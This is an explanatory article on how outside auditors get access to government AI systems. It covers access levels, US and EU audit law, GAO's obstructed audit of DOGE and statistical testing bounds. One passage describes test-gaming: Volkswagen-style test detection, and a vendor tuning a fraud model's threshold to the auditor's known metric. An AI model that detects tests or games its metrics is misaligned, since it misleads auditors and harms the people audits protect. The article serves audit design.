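# External Access to Government AI Systems: Secure Access, Redacted Disclosure, Synthetic Tests and Audit Sandboxes

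## Who examines government AI and what must stay protected

External access to government AI systems means the arrangements under which people outside an agency inspect or test the AI that the agency uses. Governments use AI to rank benefit claims, match faces, sort intelligence and support military work, and they use more of it every year. In the United States, 41 federal agencies listed more than 3,600 uses in 2025, five times the 2023 total, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by a Washington think tank. (Agencies compile these lists themselves, and clearer reporting rules probably explain part of the rise.)

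Examiners need access to material that someone has reason to keep confidential. *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), lists documentation, data, code and models as the minimum access needed for a comprehensive evaluation, subject to protections for intellectual property, privacy and security. Public commenters told NTIA that lack of access is one of the main barriers to holding AI to account.

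### Two invented systems

The benefit model belongs to a city and scores every welfare claim from 0 to 1 for the risk of fraud. The city receives 20,000 claims a year and its investigators have time for 1,000, so they start with the highest scores. A consulting firm built the model from the records of past investigations.

Real systems look much like this. From 2017, Rotterdam, a city with some 30,000 welfare recipients, flagged suspected welfare cheats with a model that the consulting firm Accenture helped to build. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) found that the model used 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions also scores people first and then passes cases to human staff, according to *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, the campaign group Foxglove's account of its three-year inquiry.

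The message model belongs to an intelligence agency. Every night it ranks a few million intercepted messages by how likely an analyst is to want them, and analysts read the top several thousand. A private firm supplied the underlying language model, which the agency trained further on messages that analysts had marked as important. The whole system is classified, including the list of languages it handles. The most similar publicly known system is Maven, which the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses to search imagery for potential targets that people then assess. Maven appears in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

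A claimant whom the benefit model wrongly flags can complain when an investigator visits, but nobody outside the agency can notice when the message model buries an important message.

### The examiners and their questions

Many people may want to look inside such systems, and they do not all want to know the same thing.

- National audit offices ask whether a system works and justifies its cost. In the UK, the National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025) considers how well placed government is to use such tools at all. The Netherlands Court of Audit developed its own framework for auditing algorithms in 2021, with norms on governance, privacy, model and data, as the INTOSAI Journal's *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government* describes. The Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial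 Intelligence*, which the German audit office wrote with its Finnish, Dutch, Norwegian and British counterparts, gives government auditors a working catalogue.
- Inspectors general, watchdogs attached to a single department or agency, ask whether officials broke rules or wasted money.
- Data protection authorities ask whether the agency may lawfully use these personal records for this purpose, and whether it uses more of them than it needs.
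- Parliamentary committees ask senior officials to answer for the system in public. The UK's Public Accounts Committee has corresponded with the head of the Department for Work and Pensions about a machine-learning model that the department adopted after a wave of suspected fraud in online applications for advance payments, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*.
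- Cleared boards, whose members hold the security clearance to read classified material, ask whether an intelligence agency stays within its legal powers.
- Contracted auditors ask what their contract tells them to ask, usually whether the system meets its specification. The US Army's Project Linchpin, for instance, buys test and evaluation services.
- Academics often ask how a system treats different groups. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* gives the example of a UK Home Office visa system that was biased against applicants of certain nationalities. Others simply try to establish what exists: Currie and Spring, in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, pieced together the benefits department's fraud analytics from the results of freedom-of-information requests.
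- Journalists ask what happened to particular people, and who decided it.

An inspector general checking whether staff followed procedure may need only logs and memos. An academic comparing error rates between nationalities needs individual records that include nationality, which are among the most sensitive data the agency could hand over.

### Four kinds of secret

**Classified sources and methods** are the people and technical means that supply intelligence, and the ways an agency uses them. If the message model's training data leaked, a foreign service could work out which of its channels the agency reads and stop using them, and an informant could die. Even a table of test results can reveal something, since a high score in an obscure dialect suggests that the agency has many messages in it. The benefit model's details are unclassified, but some also need protection, because a list of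 the answers that raise a claim's risk score would help fraudsters avoid them. That argument applies only to inputs that a claimant can fake, not to ones like age.

For the benefit model, **personal data** means files on the health, debts and households of claimants, most of whom have done nothing wrong. A leak would harm the claimants, while the city would face embarrassment and perhaps a fine. An audit for unfair treatment is also largely for the claimants' sake, but they rarely have a say in how the city weighs it against their privacy. The message model also holds personal data, from people who do not know that anyone has read their messages.

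**Vendors' trade secrets** include model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), architecture and training methods. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) notes that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, so a leak of the weights would hurt the vendor directly. A leak of the safeguards could hurt the public by helping people get round them. The paper also lists less respectable motives for secrecy, such as hiding training data that might bring a copyright claim, or obscuring which version of a model the evaluator received. The benefit model cost far less than a frontier model, and its builder's main worry is probably that another city could get it for free.

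**The auditor's own test questions** are the secret that people most often forget to protect. When they leak, the audit loses its value, which harms everyone who relies on the result. Volkswagen's cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure, and the emission controls underperformed whenever the car was not under test. Bucknall and colleagues point out that AI developers would need nothing so elaborate, since they usually know when a test is taking place and keep control of the system. Knowing how the auditor measures performance may be enough. If the firm behind the benefit model learns that the auditor will count only the share of real frauds that the model flags, it can lower the threshold until the model flags nearly everyone. Its result improves, but thousands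 of honest claimants are flagged for fraud. According to GAO, the US Office of Management and Budget told agencies in April 2025 to run independent evaluations on data that the vendor cannot reach. Test questions about weapons or cyberattacks also need protection because the questions themselves may be hazardous.

Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict in set notation. Let $P_M$ be what the model owner wants to keep private and $R_E$ what the evaluator requires from the owner. Let $P_E$ be what the evaluator wants to keep private and $R_M$ what the owner requires from the evaluator. If $P_M \cap R_E$ is not empty, there is a privacy problem. If $P_E \cap R_M$ is also not empty, the problem is mutual. An owner may have no interest in the test questions themselves, but it wants assurance that the evaluator follows the agreed rules and protects what it sees. The easiest way to get that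 assurance is to watch the evaluation, which exposes the questions.

Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge two objections to keeping evaluation methods secret: an evaluator who works in secret is hard to check, and an owner who knows the method can help improve it. The AI company Anthropic made a point similar to the second after an outside group tested one of its models, saying its staff could have helped find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about the group's approach. Bucknall and colleagues respond by proposing accreditation for evaluators and secrecy in proportion to the subject. Their position paper contains no measurements and deals with two parties, whereas the benefit model involves at least four: the city, the vendor, the auditor and the claimants.

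### Levels of access

The standard vocabulary comes from software testing, by way of *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). Suppose the benefit model consists of several hundred decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about a claim, and caseworkers see only whether the model flags the claim.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it would reveal about the benefit model |
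|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send inputs and see outputs, nothing more | Whether two invented claims that differ only in the claimant's language get different flags |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well | That the language field moves the score from, say, 0.41 to 0.58, even where the flag stays the same |
| White-box | The whole model, open to inspection and alteration | Every question that every tree asks, including those that no test happened to trigger |
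| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, logs and internal test results | That past investigators worked mainly in one district, so the "fraud" in the data partly records where they looked |

Black-box testing can cover only a tiny fraction of possible cases. Rotterdam's model had 315 inputs. Even if each were a plain yes or no, there would be more than 10^94 possible claims, so an auditor can try only those that seem worth trying. Casper and colleagues add that a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Experiments that directly compare levels of access are a better guide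 than either side's assertion.

Outside-the-box access differs in kind from white-box access. Casper and colleagues list evaluations of data and of methodology as impossible with white-box access alone. For example, an auditor could read every tree in the benefit model and never find out that the fraud labels were skewed. Many of the benefits they attribute to white-box access also apply to neural networks, where auditors can study activations (the signals inside the network) and gradients (how the output shifts with small changes). Decision trees don't have activations or gradients. For systems like the benefit model, the training data and the logs are probably more useful to an auditor than deeper access to the model itself. Casper and colleagues also describe a compromise, "de facto" white-box access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy it.

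According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), internal teams usually get white-box access, trusted third parties grey-box, regulators grey- or white-box, and outside researchers and users black-box. That ordering seems right for AI products on public sale, but it overstates outsiders' access to government systems. Anyone can type a question into a commercial chatbot, whereas no academic can try out a benefit model without filing a false claim. Rotterdam is an exception where outsiders got more than black-box access. Lighthouse's journalists obtained the training data, the model file and the code, which they called the "holy trinity of algorithmic accountability". The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) stresses how hard that was.

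*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time, which are often lumped together as "access". It combines them into three levels.

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, for at least 20 business days.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, again for at least 20 business days.
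- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for more than 20 business days.

Charnock and colleagues wrote for companies that build the most advanced models and must give evaluators "appropriate" access under an EU code of practice. They worked from public information about current practice, which fell short even on time, since outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Including time as a dimension of access also makes sense for government, where an auditor may need weeks just to understand how a city records its claims. The three access levels, which bundle the dimensions together, fit government less well. An auditor of the benefit model most needs comprehensive information with fairly shallow access to the model, and none of the levels offers that combination. Charnock and colleagues do say that a company need not grant the same level on every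 dimension, so the three dimensions are more useful here than the three levels.

### Two permissions

Many government AI systems belong at least partly to vendors, so an outside examiner may need separate permission from the agency and the vendor. More than 1,600 entries in the 2025 US inventories include details of how the system was developed. Brookings found that contractors were involved in about 63% of those systems, and in 72% of the ones already in full use. Most entries give no development details, so the true share could be much higher or lower.

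Officials at all five agencies in GAO's review named data ownership and intellectual property rights as a difficulty, though GAO looked closely at only 13 purchases, too few to generalise from. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had a model that assessed storm and flood damage from aerial images, but it could not share the model's outputs with other federal and state bodies because it had not secured the rights when it awarded the contract. An agency in that position would presumably also struggle to give the outputs to an outside auditor. On another project, the same agency used an existing contract to save time, then found that it could not require the vendor to test the product after the award.

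Agencies also tend to buy AI as a service, which often means the software runs on the vendor's machines. Such an agency may not have the model file, in which case it could give an auditor only black-box access, even if it welcomed the audit.

For the benefit model, the city can release the claim files, but perhaps only the consulting firm can release the trees and the code. An auditor may therefore need permission from both to run the claims through the model, since the city alone could provide only the claims and the flags. Access to the message model is harder to arrange. The agency controls the classified material, but the supplier of the language model may not have told the agency what data went into it, and the supplier's engineers may lack the clearance to see what it now does. Some examiners can legally demand access from an agency, but those powers may not extend to its supplier.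 Access terms are easiest to settle before the contract is signed, when the agency has more bargaining power.

### Four ways to give access

Agencies and auditors have developed four main ways round these obstacles, and each protects a different set of secrets.

- Secure access lets an examiner work on the real system in a controlled room or on a controlled computer (a secure enclave, whose operator cannot read its contents, is one version) and leave with approved findings only, which protects classified material, personal data and trade secrets, and protects the test questions too if the host cannot record them.
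- Redacted disclosure means publishing a document about the system without its sensitive passages, which can protect classified sources and methods, trade secrets and people's names, provided that readers trust whoever made the cuts.
- Synthetic tests put invented claims or messages through the system in place of real ones, which spares claimants and intelligence sources, though a vendor that logs the session still learns the auditor's questions.
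- An audit sandbox is a closed environment where the auditor runs tests on a copy of the system under agreed rules, which keeps the vendor's model and any personal data inside, and can keep the test questions from the vendor if a neutral party runs it.

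## What the law lets auditors see

Some examiners in the United States and the European Union have strong legal rights to government records, but those rights are much weaker when the records belong to an intelligence agency. Statutes are good evidence of what an auditor may request but not of what an agency will hand over, a gap that GAO spent 18 months testing in 2025 and 2026.

### GAO and the inspectors general

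GAO's right to see agency records comes from one section of federal law, *Availability of information and inspection of records* (31 U.S.C. 716). It lets the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, obtain whatever agency records the office requires for its audits. The section does not mention AI, but it covers training data, test results, logs and contracts, because these are all agency records if the agency holds them.

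When an agency stalls, GAO can escalate in three steps.

1. The Comptroller General writes to the head of the agency, giving the legal authority and the reason for the request. The U.S. Code allows the agency head 20 days to respond.
2. If the record still does not arrive, GAO may report the refusal to the president, the budget director, the attorney general and Congress.
3. After a further 20 days GAO may sue in the federal district court in Washington, which can treat disobedience as contempt.

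GAO has rarely taken the third step, a lawsuit. In 2002 it sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of his energy task force, and the judge dismissed the case because the Comptroller General had suffered no injury that would entitle him to sue. Congress responded in 2017 by expressly authorising such suits and requiring courts to recognise that authority. No court seems to have tested the provision yet.

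Under the 2011 text of the section on the legal website Justia, GAO may not sue over activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or over records that another statute specifically withholds from it. The president or the budget director can also block a suit by certifying that a record falls into a protected class, such as internal deliberations, and that releasing it would substantially impair the government's work.

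Vendors' records are harder for auditors to get. GAO can subpoena a private firm only for records that GAO already has a right to see, either by law or by agreement with the firm. Federal procurement law provides some of that right by requiring most negotiated contracts to let the Comptroller General examine records directly related to the contract. Those records clearly include invoices and probably include test reports that the agency paid for. It is much less clear whether they include the weights of a model that the vendor built years earlier and also sells to other customers.

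The Inspector General Act gives inspectors general timely access to all records available to their agency, and since 2016 only a statute that expressly names inspectors general can limit that access. They can also subpoena documents from companies, whether or not the contract mentions audits. But their job security is weak. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge found the dismissals unlawful that September but did not reinstate anyone.

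### The limits at intelligence agencies

GAO and the intelligence agencies have argued about access for decades. According to McClanahan, a lawyer who testified to a congressional subcommittee on the subject, the then head of GAO had complained that the agencies' resistance greatly impeded GAO's work, including its work for the intelligence committees. In 2010 Congress compromised by telling the Director of National Intelligence to write a directive on GAO's access rights rather than spelling them out itself. Under the U.S. Code's *Information access by the Comptroller General of the United States*, the director must consult the Comptroller General, GAO's head, but writes the directive and may amend it at any time.

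The result was *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It tells agencies to cooperate with GAO "to the fullest extent possible", as FAS's *Intelligence Agencies Are Told to Cooperate with GAO* reported at the time. (FAS is the Federation of American Scientists, which tracks government secrecy.) But it makes a large exception for audits of core intelligence work, for which agencies generally do not give GAO information. This work includes collection, analysis and analytical techniques, counterintelligence and funding. The message model clearly falls under the exception, though GAO might still be able to examine how the agency bought the underlying language model.

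An inspector general with the right clearance can see more, but agency heads can stop some audits. The Secretary of Defense may halt an inspector general's audit that touches operational plans, intelligence or counterintelligence if he judges that national security requires it, and the inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days. The heads of the CIA and of national intelligence have similar powers over their own inspectors general. Reporting these orders to Congress gives some protection, but the committee learns only that an audit stopped.

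### The budget office's rules on high-impact AI

An auditor's rights are more useful if the agency has already written down how its system works. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires federal agencies to do this. An AI system is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply minimum practices to such systems or stop using them. The practices include testing before deployment, a written impact assessment, continued monitoring, trained staff, human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

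Three features of the memorandum matter to an outsider. The agency classifies its own systems. Its chief AI officer can waive a practice, though the agency must report waivers to OMB. The independent review in the impact assessment can come from inside the agency, if the reviewer did not help develop the system. An agency that cannot inspect a system it bought must test it another way, for example by querying the service and observing its outputs. An agency can therefore comply with only black-box access, and a later auditor will then find only the results of those tests in the file.

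In December 2025, OMB directed agencies to get basic documentation, such as an acceptable-use policy and model, system or data cards, from vendors of large language models. The executive order behind that rule directed OMB to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose model weights.

The April 2025 memorandum exempts AI that forms part of a national security system, a statutory category that covers intelligence activities, codebreaking for national security, the command of forces, weapons, and systems critical to military or intelligence missions. The category excludes routine administrative software, even when a military department runs it. A Pentagon payroll model would therefore have to meet the minimum practices, while Maven and the message model would not. The public inventories that Brookings counted also omit the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, so they don't show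 how many military systems of either type exist.

The president sets separate rules for exempt systems. The Biden administration's 2024 memorandum (AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* is an unofficial copy) came with a framework of risk practices for national security uses. The Trump administration has since issued a memorandum that a Chinese analysis from Fudan University calls Memorandum 11. The memorandum has four pillars (adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability) and gives the military and intelligence agencies 120 days to review and update their AI procurement so that they can quickly bring in models from several vendors. Memoranda like these instruct agencies but give outside auditors nothing to enforce in court.

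The companies that sell such models made a promise of their own on 29 September 2026, when executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company undertakes to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. The accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no federal agency to supervise compliance, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces the auditor's task: to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". That clause leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, which tests to run and how much of the model the auditor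 may open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour, and asks what happens when the auditor helped to design the controls under review. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from strict qualifications, but the gap she describes is plain from the text. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord also concerns the companies' controls over their own models, so it opens nothing that an agency does with a model after buying it. (Access in the other direction, from developers to the government, is the subject of a separate voluntary scheme from June, which Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) describes.)

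### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives outside examiners more access, because it creates supervisors with a legal right to see documents, data and sometimes code. Most of that right applies only to systems classed as "high-risk", a category that covers listed uses in areas such as policing, migration, employment and public benefits.

**Article 2(3)** excludes from the Act any AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of body uses it, so a private contractor that runs a system for an intelligence service is also exempt. According to the Act's preamble, a system that is also used for law enforcement or civilian purposes falls under the Act for those uses. If a European intelligence agency lent its message model to the police to sort tips about burglaries, the Act would cover the police use. It is less clear who settles a dispute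 over whether a use counts as national security. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2020, in a case on the retention of phone data, that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But that case concerned duties on telecoms companies, and a court may see an agency's own software differently.

Under **Article 74**, providers must give market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce the Act, full access to documentation and to training, validation and testing data, where relevant and as far as the authorities' tasks require. Providers are those who develop a system, or have it developed, and put it into service under their own name. Access can be remote, through a software interface. The authorities also have powers under EU product-safety law, including unannounced inspections.

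Source code is the last thing an authority can see. The authority must make a reasoned request, the code must be necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and testing based on the data and documentation must have been exhausted or proved insufficient. This order suits the benefit model quite well, because that model's main fault is in its training data.

Article 74 mentions source code but not the numbers or rules that a model learned from data. An annex to the Act on private certification bodies does mention access to trained models and their parameters, also as a last resort. A vendor could therefore argue that a market surveillance authority has no right to the weights of a neural network or the trees of the benefit model. The authority could reply that no one can verify accuracy or robustness without them. There is no ruling on this yet.

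For police, border, migration and court systems, member states must choose a supervisor that is either the data protection authority or a body that meets similar conditions of independence. Welfare systems have no such rule, so their supervisor may be a general product regulator with little experience of benefits.

**Article 77** of the 2024 text lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and ombudsmen, request any documentation that the Act requires someone to create or keep for a high-risk system. They must need it for their mandate and must inform the market surveillance authority of the request. They do not get the data or the code. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone has broken fundamental rights law, they can ask the authority to organise a technical test, which it must do within a reasonable time and with their close involvement. In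 November 2025 the European Commission proposed that rights bodies instead request documents through the market surveillance authority, which would get them from the company or agency if necessary. This would give companies a single point of contact, but it would also make rights bodies dependent on a regulator that may have other priorities.

**Article 78** sets the confidentiality duties that accompany the other two articles. Everyone involved in applying the Act must protect trade secrets (including source code), classified information, and the integrity of inspections and audits. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. The Act comes closest to a secure reading room in its rules for police and migration authorities. When such an authority is itself the provider of a high-risk system in biometrics, law enforcement or migration,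 the technical documentation stays on its premises. The supervisor can demand immediate access or a copy, but only staff with the right security clearance may look at either. This rule does not apply when police buy a system from a company that remains the provider, and the company keeps its own documentation. Police and migration systems are also listed in a section of the EU's register that is closed to the public.

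Many of these rights are of limited use so far because the duties for high-risk systems have not yet started. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including benefits and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Articles 74 and 77 do not require anyone to create documents, so an equality body that asks for a benefit model's technical file before December 2027 may find that none exists. For government systems already in service, the 2024 text gives providers and public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply, and the Commission's proposal for the amendments kept that date.

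### The benefit model under both regimes

Suppose first that the city is in the EU and the high-risk duties have begun. The city will probably start by disputing that its model is high-risk. The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, and the city could argue that its model only selects whom investigators visit. That argument looks weak to a claimant who lost a benefit after the visit, but guidance or a court may have to settle it. The city cannot rely on the Act's exception for minor preparatory tasks, because it does not cover systems that profile people.

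If the model is high-risk, the examiners would probably arrive in roughly this order:

1. The data protection authority can demand all the personal data and other information it needs, and can enter the premises, under the EU's general data protection law. It does not have to wait for the AI Act's dates.
2. An equality body that suspects discrimination asks for the documentation, directly or through the market surveillance authority.
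3. If the documentation doesn't settle the matter, the equality body asks the authority to run a test, such as comparing scores for pairs of claims that differ only in language.
4. The market surveillance authority can use its own power to obtain the training, validation and testing data.
5. It asks for the source code only if those tests leave the question open.

Who must answer depends on whose name is on the system. If the consulting firm sold the model as its own product, the firm is the provider and owes the data. If the city had the model built and put it into service under its own name, the city may be the provider, and it may not have the training records unless its contract secured them. Neither can refuse just because something is a trade secret, since Article 78 addresses that objection. Either can argue that the authority is asking for more than it needs, or that tests that don't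 require the code have not yet proved insufficient. A provider that gives false or misleading answers risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, though each member state decides whether and how much its public bodies can be fined.

A national court of audit would rely on its domestic powers, as the Netherlands Court of Audit did before the Act existed. Academics and journalists get no right of access from these articles. They can complain to the market surveillance authority and hope that it looks. (The Act's regulatory sandboxes are a separate route, which a developer enters by choice.)

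If an American city used the same model, OMB's rules would not apply, because they bind federal agencies, not cities. The city's or state's own auditor would probably come first, with powers that vary by place. If federal money helps pay for the benefits, federal grant rules give the funding department, its inspector general and GAO a right to records pertinent to the grant. An inspector general could then subpoena the trees and the code from the consulting firm, which could refuse and force the matter into court. GAO would do better to ask the city first, though the city may never have received the model file.

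Auditors would be better placed if a federal agency ran the model. The agency should have an impact assessment and test results, unless it has waived the requirement or decided that the model is not high-impact. GAO could demand these documents under section 716, and the agency would have no obvious legal ground for refusing.

### What GAO got

GAO's audit of DOGE covered ordinary data systems, not AI. It is still a useful test because the records at stake (who had access, what they could change, what training they had, and what was logged) are among the first an auditor of an AI system would request, and GAO relied on the same right to get them.

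DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, was President Trump's programme to cut costs and modernise federal technology. Its founding order of January 2025 required agency heads to give its central office full and prompt access to all unclassified records and IT systems. Members of Congress, mostly the senior Democrats on Republican-controlled committees, asked GAO whether agencies had kept their data safe while DOGE teams used it. GAO examined this from March 2025 to September 2026 at six agencies: the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Department of Education, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Small Business Administration (SBA) and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA).

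GAO's *Congress and the Public Lack Assurance That Systems and Data Were Protected* (2026) says four agencies reported that their DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems. These systems handled contracts, grants, staff records and finances, and contained personal information. GAO could not establish whether team members could view or alter that information. The table combines GAO's summary with accounts in FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* and on MeriTalk, a federal technology news site.

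| Agency | What GAO received | What GAO did not receive | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFPB | Levels of access to eight systems; proof of a privacy briefing for six team members and security training for four | Proof of training for the rest; access to the systems that track incidents and user activity | Litigation or the nature of the information; "undue burden" |
| Education | Confirmation that two of six team members had access; security rules signed by five | The level of access; the sixth signature, despite repeated requests | Litigation or the nature of the information |
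| SEC | Training records for two members; evidence of a background check in progress for one and a 2017 check for another | The outcome of the 2017 check; access to the systems that track incidents and user activity | Litigation or the nature of the information |
| NOAA | Partial information on systems | Any answer on security controls | GAO lacks authority to audit at a ranking member's request |
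| SBA | Nothing on systems or controls | Everything requested on both | None reported |
| VA | A statement that contractors and DOGE liaisons had standard access | The list of systems; the level of access; any answer on controls | None reported |

When CFPB refused, it called the review a "fishing expedition", according to MeriTalk, and told GAO that its questions showed a fundamental lack of understanding of how the executive branch manages staff. CFPB and the SEC also said they had found no security or privacy incidents involving their DOGE teams. That may well be true, but GAO could not check it without the tracking systems. An auditor of the benefit model would be in much the same position if the city sent a letter saying that nobody had found any bias.

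GAO rejected each of the stated reasons. It replied that it had ample authority, that neither lawsuits nor the sensitivity of the material reduced its right to the records, and that it had routinely obtained the same kind of information from these and other agencies in past cybersecurity audits. It also pointed out that the law requires it to keep a record as confidential as the head of the supplying agency must. Some agencies still refused, even though GAO was offering the kind of protection a secure access regime provides.

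NOAA objected to who had requested the evaluation. A neighbouring section, 31 U.S.C. 717, requires GAO to evaluate a programme when either house of Congress orders it or a committee with jurisdiction requests it. A ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, is not a committee. But the same section also lets the Comptroller General start an evaluation on his own initiative, so even if NOAA was right about who had asked, it is hard to see why GAO could not go ahead. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* reports that GAO's general counsel told staff at a meeting of "some outright denials", sometimes on the same ground. Officials at the meeting named OMB, which writes the rules on high-impact AI, among the least cooperative agencies.

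Neither FedScoop nor MeriTalk mentions a lawsuit by GAO. A lawsuit would have meant a long case on a barely tested provision, and delay already favoured the agencies. The temporary organisation at the centre of DOGE closed on 4 July 2026, nearly three months before the report came out.

The six agencies are a poor sample of federal behaviour. The subject was highly contentious politically, the requesters came from the minority party, and several agencies were in court over DOGE at the time. GAO did much better elsewhere on the same subject. At the Treasury's payments bureau, it tested 14 security controls, found weaknesses in some of them and one instance of a DOGE team member not securing information properly, and made six recommendations. The bureau agreed with three and had implemented none by September 2026. At the National Labor Relations Board, GAO read the sign-in logs for the DOGE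 accounts and found no sign-ins between 16 April and 25 July 2025. Five access requests had not led to access because the DOGE staff never collected their laptops. The logs let GAO make a firm finding there, whereas CFPB and the SEC had asked it to take their word. Officials also spoke to GAO for its review of AI purchases, a less contentious subject.

A case closer to AI comes from the Department of Housing and Urban Development. It is introducing a grants platform from the software company Palantir and an AI tool to review every spending choice that grant recipients make, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog links HUD workforce cuts to delayed tech services*. The department did not respond when GAO asked it for information during an audit of staff cuts and technology services that ran from April 2025 to September 2026. Representatives of 20 outside organisations did respond, and described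 delays and lost services. GAO could tell Congress what grant recipients had experienced, but it had little to report on whether the new tools work.

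## What can be proved with limited access

When an agency grants only part of the access an auditor asks for, simple mathematics shows how much the auditor can prove. Suppose the city lets an auditor send claims to the benefit model and see which ones it flags, but withholds the model's trees, training data and code. The auditor can still set an upper limit on how often the model makes a given mistake, and can measure gaps between large groups. Measuring gaps between small groups is much harder, and so is auditing a city that wants to hide something.

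### Rare failures

The city says its model does not use the language a claimant speaks. To check, the auditor draws 3,000 of last year's 20,000 claims at random, changes only the language field in each, and runs both versions through the model. The auditor counts a claim as a failure if its flag changes, and finds no failures.

This does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, one test passes with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent tests all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The auditor looks for the rate at which a clean run would be a 5% fluke:

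$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 clean tests, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, which could still mean up to about 20 failures among the year's 20,000 claims. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives the exact minimum for a ceiling under 0.1% as 2,995 clean tests.

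Doctors have used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. It also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, points out. If only 60 of the auditor's 3,000 claims came from Dari speakers, the ceiling for Dari speakers is 3/60, or 5%. Stricter ceilings get expensive quickly. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the auditor would need 30,000 clean tests, as many claims as the city receives in a year and a half. (An auditor with grey-box access, who could watch the scores move, might need only a handful of claims.)

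The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above the ceiling, fewer than one audit in twenty would come out clean. It is not the probability that the model is fine. The rule also assumes independent tests. If the auditor wrote 30 claims and made 100 small variations of each, the effective sample may be closer to 30 than to 3,000, which would raise the ceiling to about 10%.

An auditor who checks the results every week and stops when they look good gets a ceiling that is too low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that holds whenever the tester stops. It covers a slightly different quantity, the chance that the next case will show a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The classic estimate of that chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests.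 If the auditor had found five kinds of mistake in 3,000 claims, three of them only once, the estimate would be 3/3,000, again 0.1%.

Even a correct bound applies only to cases like the ones tested. Li and colleagues assume that test inputs have the same mix of cases as real use, or differ from it in a known way. If the city starts taking claims from a new group of refugees next spring, last year's clean test result provides little evidence of how the system will handle their claims.

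A reported result of zero means little without details of how the test was run. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results published by AI developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task and Anthropic's from a set of different tasks, while Google's allowed between 5 and 30 attempts per task. Because the tests differ, putting their counts directly into the $3/n$ bound does not give comparable results.

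### Gaps between groups

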